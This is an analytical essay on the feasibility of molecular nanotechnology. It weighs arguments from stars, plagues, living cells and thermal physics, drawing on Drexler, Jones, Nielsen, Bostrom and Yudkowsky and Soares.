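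A star is also a weak source of power for its size. The Sun produces about 0.27 watts per cubic metre on average, while a resting person gives off several thousand times as much heat per cubic metre. Producing one gigawatt of heat, roughly a third of what a large nuclear reactor makes, would take nearly four cubic kilometres of average solar material. The Sun is bright because it is huge. Its fuel burns slowly because the first step in its main reaction is so improbable that a typical hydrogen nucleus in the core takes billions of years to undergo it.

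Engineers who want fusion power therefore cannot build a small star. They use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse much more easily, and heat them to around 150 million degrees Celsius, ten times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Some use magnetic fields to hold a very thin gas for seconds or minutes. Others use lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which fuses before it flies apart.

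Both methods have produced fusion, but no power station uses either. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The facility's best shot by the spring of 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, still a small fraction of the electricity used. In 2023, JET, a magnetic machine in England, released 69 megajoules over about five seconds, less than the energy needed to heat the gas. ITER, a much larger magnetic machine in France, should produce ten times as much power as goes into heating its fuel, but it will never generate electricity. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, it will start running on deuterium and tritium in 2039.

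The history of fusion is a useful check on the figures in the Bayesian example, because researchers had a working component very early. Physicists in Cambridge fused deuterium in 1934, and within twenty years American engineers had built the hydrogen bomb. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. He was right that it was physically possible. But he could not learn from the stars, the laboratory reaction or the bomb how long it would take to hold hot gas steady, or whether the reactor's walls would survive.

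Advocates of molecular nanotechnology can also take some comfort from this story. Jones was suspicious of the transhumanist vision partly because it had hardly changed in fifteen years. The reader who mentioned the lack of effort replied that the vision of fusion power had hardly changed in forty years, and that some worthwhile problems take a long time. The reply is fair, because slow progress does not show that a technology is infeasible, though it does count against anyone who promised it soon.

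### What the Black Death proves

The other half of the argument's slogan is plagues, such as the Black Death, which reached Sicily in 1347, England in 1348 and Moscow by about 1353. Historians estimate that it killed between about a third and 60 percent of Europe's people. A bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre across caused it, so a microscopic thing that copies itself can kill people across a continent without intelligence or a plan.

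That fact makes part of the case for dangerous molecular machines more believable. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of that case, describes the idea that once a single nanofactory exists, exponential growth will quickly turn it into a vast army. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if it and all its descendants divided every hour, they would outweigh the Earth in about five and a half days. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, and some divide faster than that, but they have never come close to outweighing the planet because they run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste or get eaten.

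The plague was limited by its need for living hosts, and it crossed Europe no faster than people, animals and goods could carry it. As it spread, it also left fewer people to infect. An epidemic grows only while each case causes more than one new case on average. Suppose that each sick person would infect two others if nobody were immune. Once half the population has recovered with immunity or died, each case causes only one new case on average, and the epidemic stops growing. In the simplest mathematical model, infections continue as the epidemic declines, eventually reaching about 80 percent of the population. The Black Death was more complicated because rats and fleas also carried it, and scientists still argue about how much each contributed. But it too died down while many people were still alive, then came back repeatedly for centuries.

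A microbe's deadliness also depends on facts that the laws of physics don't specify. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that whether something causes a pandemic depends heavily on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. He adds that the laws of biology come partly from accidents in the history of life. The same microbe could devastate one population but do little harm to another previously exposed to it.

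An advocate could answer that engineers might design a machine to avoid these limits. A machine that ran on sunlight and air would not need hosts, and no immune system would have been exposed to it before. This may be true, but the Black Death is not evidence for it, because the plague spread quickly by using the warmth, water and ready-made food in human bodies. An advocate would still have to show that a machine could copy itself as fast without these.

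### The argument applies to safety as well

The rules-of-matter argument also applies to claims about safety. The same laws that made vaccines possible also allow plagues, so it does not follow that new discoveries will be safe because science has been safe so far, or has at least done far more good than harm, as people sometimes argue. If the success of science is not enough to show that a molecular factory will work, we cannot conclude that the next powerful technology will be harmless just because civilization has survived.

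Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, made a mistake of this kind about the atomic bomb. Nielsen quotes his prediction: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. But everything he knew about explosives came from chemical ones, and nuclear fission releases energy in a different way.

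*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) contrasts this kind of expert intuition with the warning that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. Szilard and Einstein made detailed claims about which materials would split and why, how this could lead to a runaway process, and what the government should do. By then, physicists in Paris and New York had also found in experiments that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, which a chain reaction needs. Leahy and Szilard lived under the same laws and both knew that science worked, but Szilard was right because he had evidence about uranium.

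A safe record is some evidence that future technologies will be safe, but weaker evidence than people may think. Suppose, for illustration, that every major technology has the same unknown chance of destroying civilization, and that someone starts out treating every value of that chance as equally likely. After 100 technologies without a disaster, this person should put the chance that the next one causes a disaster at about 1 percent, and the chance that at least one of the next 100 does at almost 50 percent. The starting assumption is probably too pessimistic, but the example also assumes that later technologies are no more dangerous than earlier ones, which is too optimistic if technology keeps getting more powerful. The record is also limited as evidence because nobody would be alive to report one that included such a disaster.

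Another reassuring argument is that if a disaster were easy to cause, it would already have happened by chance. This argument works in some cases. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as violent in the atmosphere for billions of years. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole programme on Earth.

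Nielsen uses ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that turns any water it touches into more of itself, to show where this kind of argument fails. Someone could argue that ice-nine must be impossible, because otherwise it would have formed by accident and the oceans would be solid. But water molecules can form so many arrangements that billions of years of random motion have tried only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understood water deeply would not search at random and might find an arrangement that nature has missed. Nielsen does not think ice-nine is likely, but he argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from searches guided by understanding, so their absence from nature offers little reassurance.

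### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Civilization has survived its discoveries so far, but that does not guarantee it will survive future ones. Bostrom made this concern precise in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis," the idea that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization changes how it governs itself.

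Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone else opposes. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems, especially where national security is involved. And people's motives vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if the available technology makes this combination disastrous.

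Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s or 1940s had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons. In reality, the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and only governments have built the bomb. He concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". Nielsen adds that the obstacle is getting the right material, not the cost of energy. At wholesale prices, the electrical energy equal to an explosion of 1,000 tonnes of TNT would cost around $50,000. Nobody in 1930 could have known that the material would be hard to get from the fact that nature is lawful, or from the success of physics up to then.

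Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. But magnesium burns hot enough to take the oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so a curious chemist with a little pure oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The idea would sound absurd to the inhabitants until they knew a good deal of chemistry, and after that almost anyone could start such a fire.

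Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a rough opposite, the friendly world hypothesis. On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they keep governing themselves as they do now. Nielsen wanted a position that was interesting in itself, with a range of others between it and Bostrom's, so he did not define it as the exact denial of Bostrom's hypothesis. He says that he took a friendly world for granted for most of his life.

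Evidence could favour either hypothesis, but more is needed to show that the world is friendly. A single cheap, simple method of mass destruction with no good defence, which Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, would be enough to show that the world is vulnerable. He admits that scientists find it tempting to prove that such a recipe exists, but he thinks they should resist. Showing that the world is friendly requires ruling out every such recipe, including those that depend on science nobody has done yet. Researchers can still make progress one danger at a time. In the 1940s, for example, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and found that the air would lose heat too fast for the reaction to spread.

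Some people look for evidence of a vulnerable world in the fact that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. This would be explained equally well if most civilizations destroyed themselves soon after they developed advanced technology or if intelligent life hardly ever arose, so it does little to show whether the world is vulnerable or friendly. Nielsen quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1978 considered the idea that civilizations tend to destroy themselves and called such despair "quite premature".

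Even knowing all the laws of physics would not be enough to tell whether a technology is ruinous. Nielsen used to think it would, but he changed his mind. The answer also depends on the surroundings the technology enters and on the order in which people invent things. A missile shield, for instance, would have a different effect if it came before long-range missiles than if it came after. The order would be irrelevant only for a threat that beats every possible defence. Nielsen thinks a cheap way of making a large black hole on Earth is logically possible but implausible. He considers self-copying machines that are easy to make and hard to stop more plausible.

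Bostrom says it is an open question whether the world is vulnerable, although he thinks confidence that it is not would be unreasonable. Nielsen goes further and expects that people will one day discover recipes for ruin if science continues under present institutions. He offers this as an opinion and says a detailed argument would need far more space. He suspects that people's views depend largely on their training, and that physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of how much potential is hidden in matter. That may explain the disagreement, but it does not show which group is right. Bostrom's position fits the evidence better, since nobody has found such a recipe and nobody has a general reason to think that none exists. How much caution this possibility justifies is a separate question about stakes.

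### What nature's extremes add

Advocates have a good reply to the rules-of-matter argument. They can grant that the existence of laws shows very little, but argue that plagues and stars show what matter can do. If nature produced such extremes without a designer, people should widen their estimates of what deliberate design could achieve. *If Anyone Builds It* treats living things as marvels of nano-scale engineering that can inform guesses about what an AI smarter than humans might do.

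*The basic argument for the feasibility of transhumanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the reply, starting from Yudkowsky's map of all possible minds, on which every human mind fits inside one tiny circle. Similarly, life on Earth is a tiny part of all the life that could have evolved. An engineer might also be able to design forms of life that evolution could never reach because no chain of small, useful mutations leads to them. Nanotechnology would cover even more possibilities, since it need not resemble life.

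Readers of the post identified the weak point in its argument. One noted that "there's a huge design space for impossibilities as well". Another objected that nobody knows whether the unexplored part contains any chemistry that works as well as life's and could survive in conditions on Earth. A third compared evolution to a thermostat. The temperatures in a house cover a tiny part of the physically possible range because the thermostat keeps them there, and natural selection may likewise remove most alternatives because they work badly.

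An experiment on proteins gives some support to both sides. There are about 10^104 possible chains of 80 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and life has tried almost none of them. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak reported making about six trillion random chains of that length and looking for any that could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one chain in 100 billion could, so readers who expect most of the design space to be useless are right. But if that fraction holds throughout, roughly 10^93 of the chains would bind ATP, so the advocates are also right that evolution has left a great deal untried. However, the experiment tested only one simple task, and it does not show that any of those chains could do far more than known proteins do.

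Nature's extremes also depend on particular conditions. The star has to be enormous to produce its energy, and the plague could copy itself across a continent only by living inside animals. Nielsen notes that something like a runaway swarm of self-copying machines has happened at least twice on Earth, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Both events transformed the planet, which supports the advocates' claims about scale. But oxygen took many millions of years to build up, so the second event is no evidence that such a change could be fast. The machines that advocates describe would copy themselves like bacteria, be as hard as diamond and follow instructions like a factory robot. Nature has examples of the first two properties separately but not together, so it supports the separate abilities much better than the combination.

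In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the particular technologies in their story are speculative, such as a method of pulling hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in a reactor that captures nearly all the energy. But they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would run close to the limits of physics, whatever technologies it used. They add that the exact distance from those limits does not matter, because the effects would very likely reach beyond the Earth anyway.

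Many physical limits depend on what people can already build. In the comments on his post, Jones separates two kinds of loss in a power grid. Engineers could in theory remove the losses from resistance in the cables, but not most of the losses from the turbines, because thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency that depends on the turbine's operating temperature. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, a turbine can turn at most 66 percent of the heat into work. If the hot end could run at 1,500 °C, the maximum would be 83 percent. That would require parts that stay strong at 1,500 °C for years, and the laws of thermodynamics do not determine whether any material can do that.

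## Living cells as proof that molecular machines can exist

A bacterium resembles the machines Drexler proposed much more closely than a star does. It can multiply, and it contains thousands of ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions. Richard Jones considers Drexler's approach the least likely way to reach advanced nanotechnology, but he writes in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World, that Drexler's most compelling argument comes from cell biology.

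### How a ribosome works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of mostly 10 to 25 atoms each. Cells use about 20 kinds, and a typical protein contains hundreds of them. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape determines what the protein can do. A cell can therefore store a protein's design as a list of amino acids.

The list is in the cell's DNA, in an alphabet of four chemical letters. The cell turns it into a protein as follows.

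1. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, copies a stretch of DNA into a similar molecule called messenger RNA.
2. A ribosome attaches to the messenger RNA at the place where the instructions start. Each group of three letters, called a codon, stands for one amino acid or for "stop".
3. Smaller molecules called transfer RNAs drift around the cell. Each carries an amino acid at one end and has three letters at the other that pair with a matching codon. They bump into the ribosome at random. The wrong ones usually fall away, and the right one stays.
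4. The ribosome holds the new amino acid against the end of the growing chain, where the two bond. It then moves along by three letters, and the next codon is ready for its transfer RNA.
5. At a stop codon, the ribosome releases the chain, which folds up.

For example, a ribosome reading the message AUG GGC AAA UAA joins methionine, glycine and lysine into a chain, then stops. A ribosome in a fast-growing bacterium adds up to about 20 amino acids per second, so it can make a protein of 300 amino acids in about 15 seconds. It inserts roughly one wrong amino acid in every 1,000 to 10,000, so between 3 and 26 percent of such proteins contain at least one error. Cells survive these errors because many are harmless and because cells constantly break down and replace their proteins.

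The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares the ribosome to a universal 3D printer, at least for the building blocks of life. The comparison is useful, but unlike a printer, a ribosome relies on the right molecule bumping into it. It also controls the molecule's position only at the last moment, unlike Drexler's machines. The biologist Steven Vogel, consulted for Prospect's *A mechanical nature*, warns that people tend to recognize a machine in nature only after engineers have built something like it. They can then easily overlook the differences.

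A ribosome cannot copy itself either. It is made of protein and RNA. Ribosomes make the protein parts of new ribosomes, but other enzymes make the RNA parts and copy the DNA. Only the whole cell can copy itself, which some bacteria do in about 20 minutes when they have plenty of food.

### What the cell proves

Since cells exist, no law of nature forbids machines that follow stored instructions and copy themselves. Such machines can also be constructed, because the first cells arose from materials on the early Earth, which meets Deutsch's condition that there must be a route to the first machine. People can already use some of this machinery. In 1978, researchers in California put synthetic genes for human insulin into bacteria, whose ribosomes then made the hormone's two chains.

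People disagree about how much more the cell proves. In June 2007, a blogger critical of transhumanism accused Drexler of claiming that his ideas were feasible because nobody had disproved them. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, responded in a comment that Drexler was only talking about "artificial, programmable ribosomes", and asked why the existence of living organisms did not validate him. Dale Carrico, a critic of futurism who taught rhetoric, replied in *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007) on his blog, Amor Mundi.

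Carrico thought that using the word "artificial" conceded a difference between organisms, which exist, and Drexler's machines, which do not. The argument from one to the other is therefore an analogy and not a valid deduction. He accepted that the analogy might have some merit, but not that it could support everything enthusiasts wanted it to. He complained that they treat analogies that illustrate very broad ideas as evidence that a technology is practical, inevitable or even close.

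Carrico is right about the logic, but the same reply would apply to any machine that nobody has built yet, including one that engineers will finish next year. The strength of an analogy depends on how the two things differ. Anissimov's phrase obscures the main difference, because natural ribosomes are already programmable, as the insulin experiment showed. Drexler's machines would have to build directly with other materials, which ribosomes can't do.

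| | What cells demonstrate | What Drexler's factories would need |
|---|---|---|
| Working parts | Soft, flexible proteins | Rigid parts, often diamond-like |
| Surroundings | Water, usually warm | A vacuum inside the factory |
| Delivery of materials | Mostly random motion | Conveyors and arms |
| Products | Proteins, and whatever proteins can help to make | A much wider range of materials |
| Source of the design | Billions of years of natural selection | Deliberate engineering |

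Cells do make some hard materials. Bone contains crystals of calcium phosphate, and wood gets much of its stiffness from lignin, which has many strong bonds. But the machinery that makes these materials is soft. Cells are therefore proof that soft molecular machines can make hard products, but not that molecular machines with hard working parts can exist.

It also gives limited support to the idea of a general-purpose factory. A ribosome can make so many proteins because every protein is a chain of parts from the same small set, joined by the same kind of bond. Foresight Institute's *Debate with Soft Machines continues* quotes Jones's argument that general-purpose manufacturing would be convincing only if there were a comparable way to represent all material things. On his blog, Soft Machines, he says that treating atoms like bits of data will prove very limiting. To control how a material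 interacts with light, for example, a designer needs the quantum theory of many electrons acting together.

An advocate replied that people need better manufacturing systems before they can build better systems of any other kind. That would make a general-purpose factory valuable, but it isn't evidence that one is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a way around the ribosome's limits. Ribosomes make proteins, which can move and join other materials. This could produce smaller, more precise tools that could build with stronger materials. They think genomes could almost certainly produce tiny arms that manipulate individual atoms. Such an arm would be unlikely to evolve, they argue, because it would be useless until complete. This explains why no organism has one, but does not show that one would work.

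Living cells also fall a little short of proving that molecular machines could copy themselves as fast as claimed. Yudkowsky and Soares offer algae, which can double in less than a day, as examples of solar-powered factories that copy themselves, but the machines they describe would double every hour on sunlight and air. Bacteria that double in less than an hour rely on ready-made food. The fastest known microbes that live on light need between one and a half and two hours, even in a laboratory with bright lamps and extra carbon dioxide. This difference matters because after a day, a machine that doubled every two hours would have about 4,000 copies, while one that doubled every hour would have about 17 million.

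### Biology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the abilities of cells as a minimum that better designers could easily exceed. One of their reasons is that natural selection is slow. A mutation that improves an organism's reproductive success by 3 percent, which is a large advantage, has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that does spread takes 768 generations on average to do so.

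Another reason is that evolution cannot produce some designs. If an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. One example of the result is a nerve between a giraffe's brain and throat. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a direct route to the gills, but the giraffe's runs down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up, a length of about 15 feet. An engineer could move the nerve, but evolution could do so only through several simultaneous changes, none of which would help by itself.

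The argument about slowness is much weaker for molecular machines than for giraffes. Ribosomes and many other basic parts of the cell evolved in microbes, which have enormous populations and short generations. If bacteria divided every hour, they would go through 768 generations in 32 days, and they have been evolving for more than three billion years. The argument about simultaneous changes is stronger, because more time helps much less when every intermediate step is useless or harmful.

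There is good evidence that evolution has missed useful designs. *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (Vogel, 2003) lists several inventions that are common in human technology but absent or very rare in living things. No known organism contains a metallic material, although every cell can handle metal atoms. None weaves threads into cloth or flies by being lighter than air. Wheels and axles exist in nature only at the molecular scale, and Yudkowsky and Soares count just three cases of a freely rotating wheel evolving.

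They also think protein is a poor building material. Strong bonds link the amino acids in a chain, but the forces that keep the chain folded are at least ten times weaker, possibly hundreds. They argue that this weakness made evolution easier, because a small change to a loosely folded protein often produces something that still works.

Vogel's figures suggest that stiffness is the more important difference. In his comparison, spider silk, which is a protein, can withstand about as much pull as steel of the same thickness, 2 gigapascals. But steel is 20 times stiffer, so it stretches much less under the same load. Silk's stretchiness helps a web stop a flying insect without breaking. A machine that places atoms exactly would need stiff parts, and proteins are not a good material for them.

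Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how far biology may be from the limits of what is possible with an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, who writes about medical nanotechnology, designed on paper in 1998. It would be a pressure tank of diamond or sapphire-like crystal, a thousandth of a millimetre across. Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and proposed filling it to only 1,000. It would then deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design may not work and that building it is "another matter entirely". The calculation gives good reason to think that a small crystal tank could hold more oxygen than a blood cell, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could make one with working pumps, sensors and a computer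 inside.

### Jones's soft machines

Jones accepts the existence proof but draws a different lesson from it. In *Right and wrong lessons from biology* (Soft Machines, 2006), he describes two extreme views. On what he calls the engineers' view, nature shows what random design can achieve with unsuitable materials, so people with better materials should easily do better. On the opposite view, evolution searches so effectively that its designs are probably close to the best possible for their surroundings. Jones presumes the truth is somewhere in between, but he is closer to the second view.

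His main reason is that physics has different effects at different sizes. In Physics World he asks readers to imagine a submarine shrunk to the size of a large molecule. An ordinary submarine keeps gliding after its engine stops because inertia dominates its motion. For the tiny one, the water's viscosity would matter far more than inertia. Even a bacterium, which is much larger, coasts less than the width of an atom when it stops swimming. Water molecules would also constantly knock the tiny submarine around (Brownian motion) and bend its parts. Surfaces attract each other so strongly at this scale that the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

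Cells make use of both the random motion of molecules and the attraction between them. When a protein folds, for example, random knocks from the surrounding water help it move through different shapes. The parts of the chain that mix poorly with water tend to gather on the inside, and their attraction helps to hold the fold together. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres in the cell, has two "feet" and can take up to 200 steps per second. While one foot holds on, a change in the molecule's shape swings the other forward, and random motion brings it to its next foothold. Kinesin needs the shaking that a designer of rigid machines has to suppress.

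Jones therefore sees biology as a different kind of nanotechnology rather than a poor version of Drexler's. He thinks the quickest way forward is to take parts such as molecular motors out of cells and use them in artificial devices. Later, chemists might apply the same design principles to synthetic materials. Bensaude-Vincent (2004) notes in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology* that Drexler and his opponents both describe living systems as machines but have strikingly different views of them.

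The Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* points out that even Jones's book *Soft Machines* says rigid machines break no physical law. Jones suspects that they would work only in a narrow range of conditions, and says they would have almost no economic importance if they needed a vacuum and low temperatures. That seems too strong for machines used in a factory, since chipmakers already do much of their work in vacuum chambers and sell the products. It is a better objection to machines that have to work in the open air or in blood.

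The claim that evolution's designs are nearly optimal also applies only to the tasks and surroundings they evolved for. In a discussion of Jones's views, *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, one reader replied that *Nanosystems* is mainly about abilities that living things lack. If so, cells are not evidence that Drexler's machines would perform badly, but they are also weaker evidence that those machines can be built.

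### Are cells already near their chemical limits?

One online critic goes further than Jones and argues from chemistry that cells already do almost everything useful that a self-copying machine could do at ordinary temperatures. The critic's first reason is that controlled chemistry needs flexible parts. An enzyme changes shape to grip the right molecule and to use the energy from one reaction to drive another. Richard Smalley had made a related point to Drexler, that controlling a reaction requires something very much like an enzyme. But an arm made of flexible parts would shake too much at room temperature to place atoms exactly. If a machine with rigid arms still needed enzymes, it would also need ribosomes to make them, and the arms would add little.

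The critic's second reason is that the machine would need water inside it. Without water, small parts would clump together. Water also dissolves charged atoms better than other liquids and takes part in many useful reactions. A vacuum would be even worse than dry air, because gas would leak in whenever the machine took in materials, and pumping it out would use too much energy.

In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England calculated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires for anything with the same growth rate, durability and internal order. This supports the idea that cells are efficient, and it means engineers could save little energy by finding a better way to copy the same bacterium. The calculation does not cover how strong a different machine could be, or what it could make.

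Defenders of Drexler have answers to both chemical objections. Parts firmly bonded in place cannot drift together and clump. A molecule can also bend without relying on weak forces, because many strong single bonds can rotate. Creating a vacuum at this size also takes little energy. A perfect pump would need about a ten-trillionth of a joule to empty a cubic micrometre against atmospheric pressure, while a bacterium uses several thousand times as much energy to grow a copy of itself. Energy use would become a serious problem only if the pump were very inefficient or the chamber leaked quickly. Nobody has built such a pump, so neither side knows how bad the leaks would be.

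The critic also has to rule out every possible design. Yet the critic admits that some improvements are possible, and claims to have designed a more efficient way for cells to turn carbon dioxide into useful molecules. Geneticists have made changes to life that evolution could hardly have made in small steps. In 2023, a team led from Harvard reported that a strain of *E. coli* with an altered genetic code resisted every virus they tested. They started from a strain in which other researchers had replaced more than 18,000 codons. But the result was still a soft machine in water, so it shows that designers can improve on cells, not that they can replace them with something rigid.

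### Birds and aircraft

Advocates often compare cells to birds. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and engineers then built aircraft that fly very differently and do much more. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, aircraft can carry 10,000 times as much weight as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. They argue that the effects would be decisive if a superintelligence could make systems that are to cells what aircraft are to birds.

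The comparison shows that a natural example need not be an upper limit. But aircraft outdid birds partly by being larger, and birds could not grow as large because the power needed to fly increases faster than muscle mass. A bird ten times as long, with the same shape, would weigh 1,000 times as much but have only 100 times the wing area. Because lift grows with the square of speed, it would have to fly about 3.2 times as fast to stay up. It would then need about 3,200 times the power from 1,000 times as much muscle, so each kilogram of muscle would have to deliver more than three times its usual power. The heaviest birds that fly today weigh around 20 kilograms. Engineers got past this limit with engines, which, as Vogel notes, can produce much more power for their weight than muscle.

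Molecular machines would have to outperform cells at the size of a cell or smaller, so flying machines as small as insects are a fairer test than large aircraft. Engineers have found these much harder to build. In 2019, researchers at Harvard flew a winged robot weighing about a quarter of a gram without a power cable. It stayed up for about half a second, powered by lamps three times as bright as sunlight. A bumblebee of similar weight carries its own fuel and can forage for an hour or more. Later robots may do far better than this early attempt, but the success of large aircraft did not show how hard it would be to build insect-sized ones.

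The transistor is a better example for the advocates. Its working part is far smaller than a neuron, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it switches tens of millions of times faster. It is also dry, rigid and crystalline, so it shows that a hard design can greatly outperform a soft one at a very small scale. Jones concedes in Soft Machines that biology makes little use of electrons moving over more than a few nanometres. But an assembler would have to move atoms and its own parts, not just electrons. Transistors are also made in factories full of large machines, not by other transistors.

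## Drexler's machines tested against heat and chemistry

Whether an assembler could put atoms where they belong depends on how far heat shakes its parts and how atoms react when they touch. Drexler worked on both problems in *Nanosystems*, and most serious criticism of molecular nanotechnology concerns his answers.

### The design in *Nanosystems*

The factory Drexler described to GiveWell could fit on a desk or be larger. It would take in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and enormous numbers of molecular devices inside would process them. In *Nanosystems*, each device positions reactive molecular fragments to within about 0.1 nanometres (nm), more than a million times per second.

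In his 1990 debate with Garfinkel, Drexler had already outlined how an arm would get its materials. Combined with the later design, his outline gives roughly these steps:

1. Binding sites, similar to those on proteins, pick the right molecules out of a liquid outside the factory.
2. Machinery inside attaches each molecule to a tool and turns it into a reactive fragment.
3. A conveyor carries the tool to an arm, which picks it up by a standard handle.
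4. The arm presses the fragment against the workpiece, and a bond forms.
5. The arm pulls the tool away. If the bond to the tool breaks and the bond to the workpiece holds, the fragment stays behind.
6. The empty tool goes back for reloading.

The moving parts would be made of diamond or similar solids, in which strong bonds run in every direction. The arms would work in a near-perfect vacuum, because a fragment reactive enough to bond to the workpiece would also bond to most stray molecules that hit it.

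### How far heat moves an arm

Everything warmer than absolute zero jiggles. An arm that is fixed at one end behaves like a spring, and its stiffness, s, is the force needed to push the tip a given distance. On average, heat gives such a spring an energy of ½kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A spring whose tip has moved a distance x stores an energy of ½sx². Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

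x = √(kT/s)

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Heat then typically displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) by 0.02 nm, and the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m by 0.2 nm. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nm apart, so the stiff arm's tip typically moves about an eighth of the distance between atoms, and the soft arm's tip moves more than the full distance.

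Mistakes happen when the tip occasionally swings farther than usual. The table assumes, for illustration, that a placement fails whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nm off to either side.

| Stiffness | Temperature | Typical displacement | Chance of a failed placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.02 nm | About 1 in a million |
| 0.1 N/m | 300 K | 0.2 nm | 62% |
| 0.1 N/m | 77 K | 0.1 nm | 33% |
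| 0.1 N/m | 4 K | 0.02 nm | About 1 in 50,000 |

The chance of failure is very sensitive to stiffness. At 300 K, a part that took a billion placements would contain roughly 900 errors if the arm's stiffness were 10 N/m. At 20 N/m, the chance of failure would be about 4 in a trillion per placement, so the part would almost certainly contain no errors. The last two rows show that cooling can partly make up for low stiffness, although the formula leaves out quantum motion, which becomes more important near absolute zero.

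Diamond can provide the necessary stiffness. A solid square diamond rod, 100 nm long and 20 nm thick, has a stiffness of about 42 N/m at its free end, compared with about 0.12 N/m for a rod of the same size made of a fairly stiff protein. Heat therefore rules out a protein arm with these dimensions for placing single atoms at room temperature, but not a diamond one.

Drexler accepts the second conclusion. He told GiveWell that the first machine on his preferred path is a printer made of biological molecules that works in a liquid and is accurate to only about a nanometre. He expects thermal motion to prevent it from positioning small molecules. Instead, it would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and larger building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there.

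### The chemists' objections of 1990

The MIT chemists whom Garfinkel consulted raised the problem of heat two years before *Nanosystems* appeared. Robert Silby told Garfinkel that molecules vibrate and bend, so Drexler's parts would not work mechanically as drawn. Drexler answered that all objects vibrate and bend and machines work regardless, so the question is how much they do so. This objection is about difficulty, and a designer can answer it by calculating how much the parts will vibrate and bend.

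Garfinkel also argued that a lone atom would stick to the robot arm, and that pulling it off might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not handle lone atoms. They would move small reactive groups into place, and each reaction would add one or several atoms. Garfinkel then asked how one arm could hold so many different fragments, when nearly every fragment in a cell needs its own protein. Drexler proposed a limited set of specialized tools that could build complicated products in many simple steps. Garfinkel thought this restated the question. He was right that Drexler had not shown which tools would be enough, but that did not show that such a machine was impossible.

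Danheiser made a much stronger claim, that some of Drexler's structures could not exist. One design for a mechanical computer contained a ring of four atoms resembling cyclobutadiene, a molecule that reacts with copies of itself once it warms to about 25 K. Drexler pointed out that two rings must meet in the right orientation to react, which they could not do if the machine held them apart. He telephoned Danheiser, who agreed, according to Drexler.

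Garfinkel began with a similar belief, that physics and chemistry would never allow machines so small and complex. In his second article, he conceded that nobody can prove that something cannot exist, since Drexler could replace any faulty arrangement of atoms with another. An error in one drawing therefore does not refute Drexler's general claim, but the drawings are also weak evidence for it until someone has checked a complete design.

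### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that no design for an assembler could work. He pointed out that a typical chemical reaction involves the coordinated movement of five to fifteen atoms. To control a reaction, he argued, an assembler would need a finger for each atom, and that many fingers would not fit in so small a space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the fingers would bond to the atoms they carried and fail to let go. He considered both problems fundamental.

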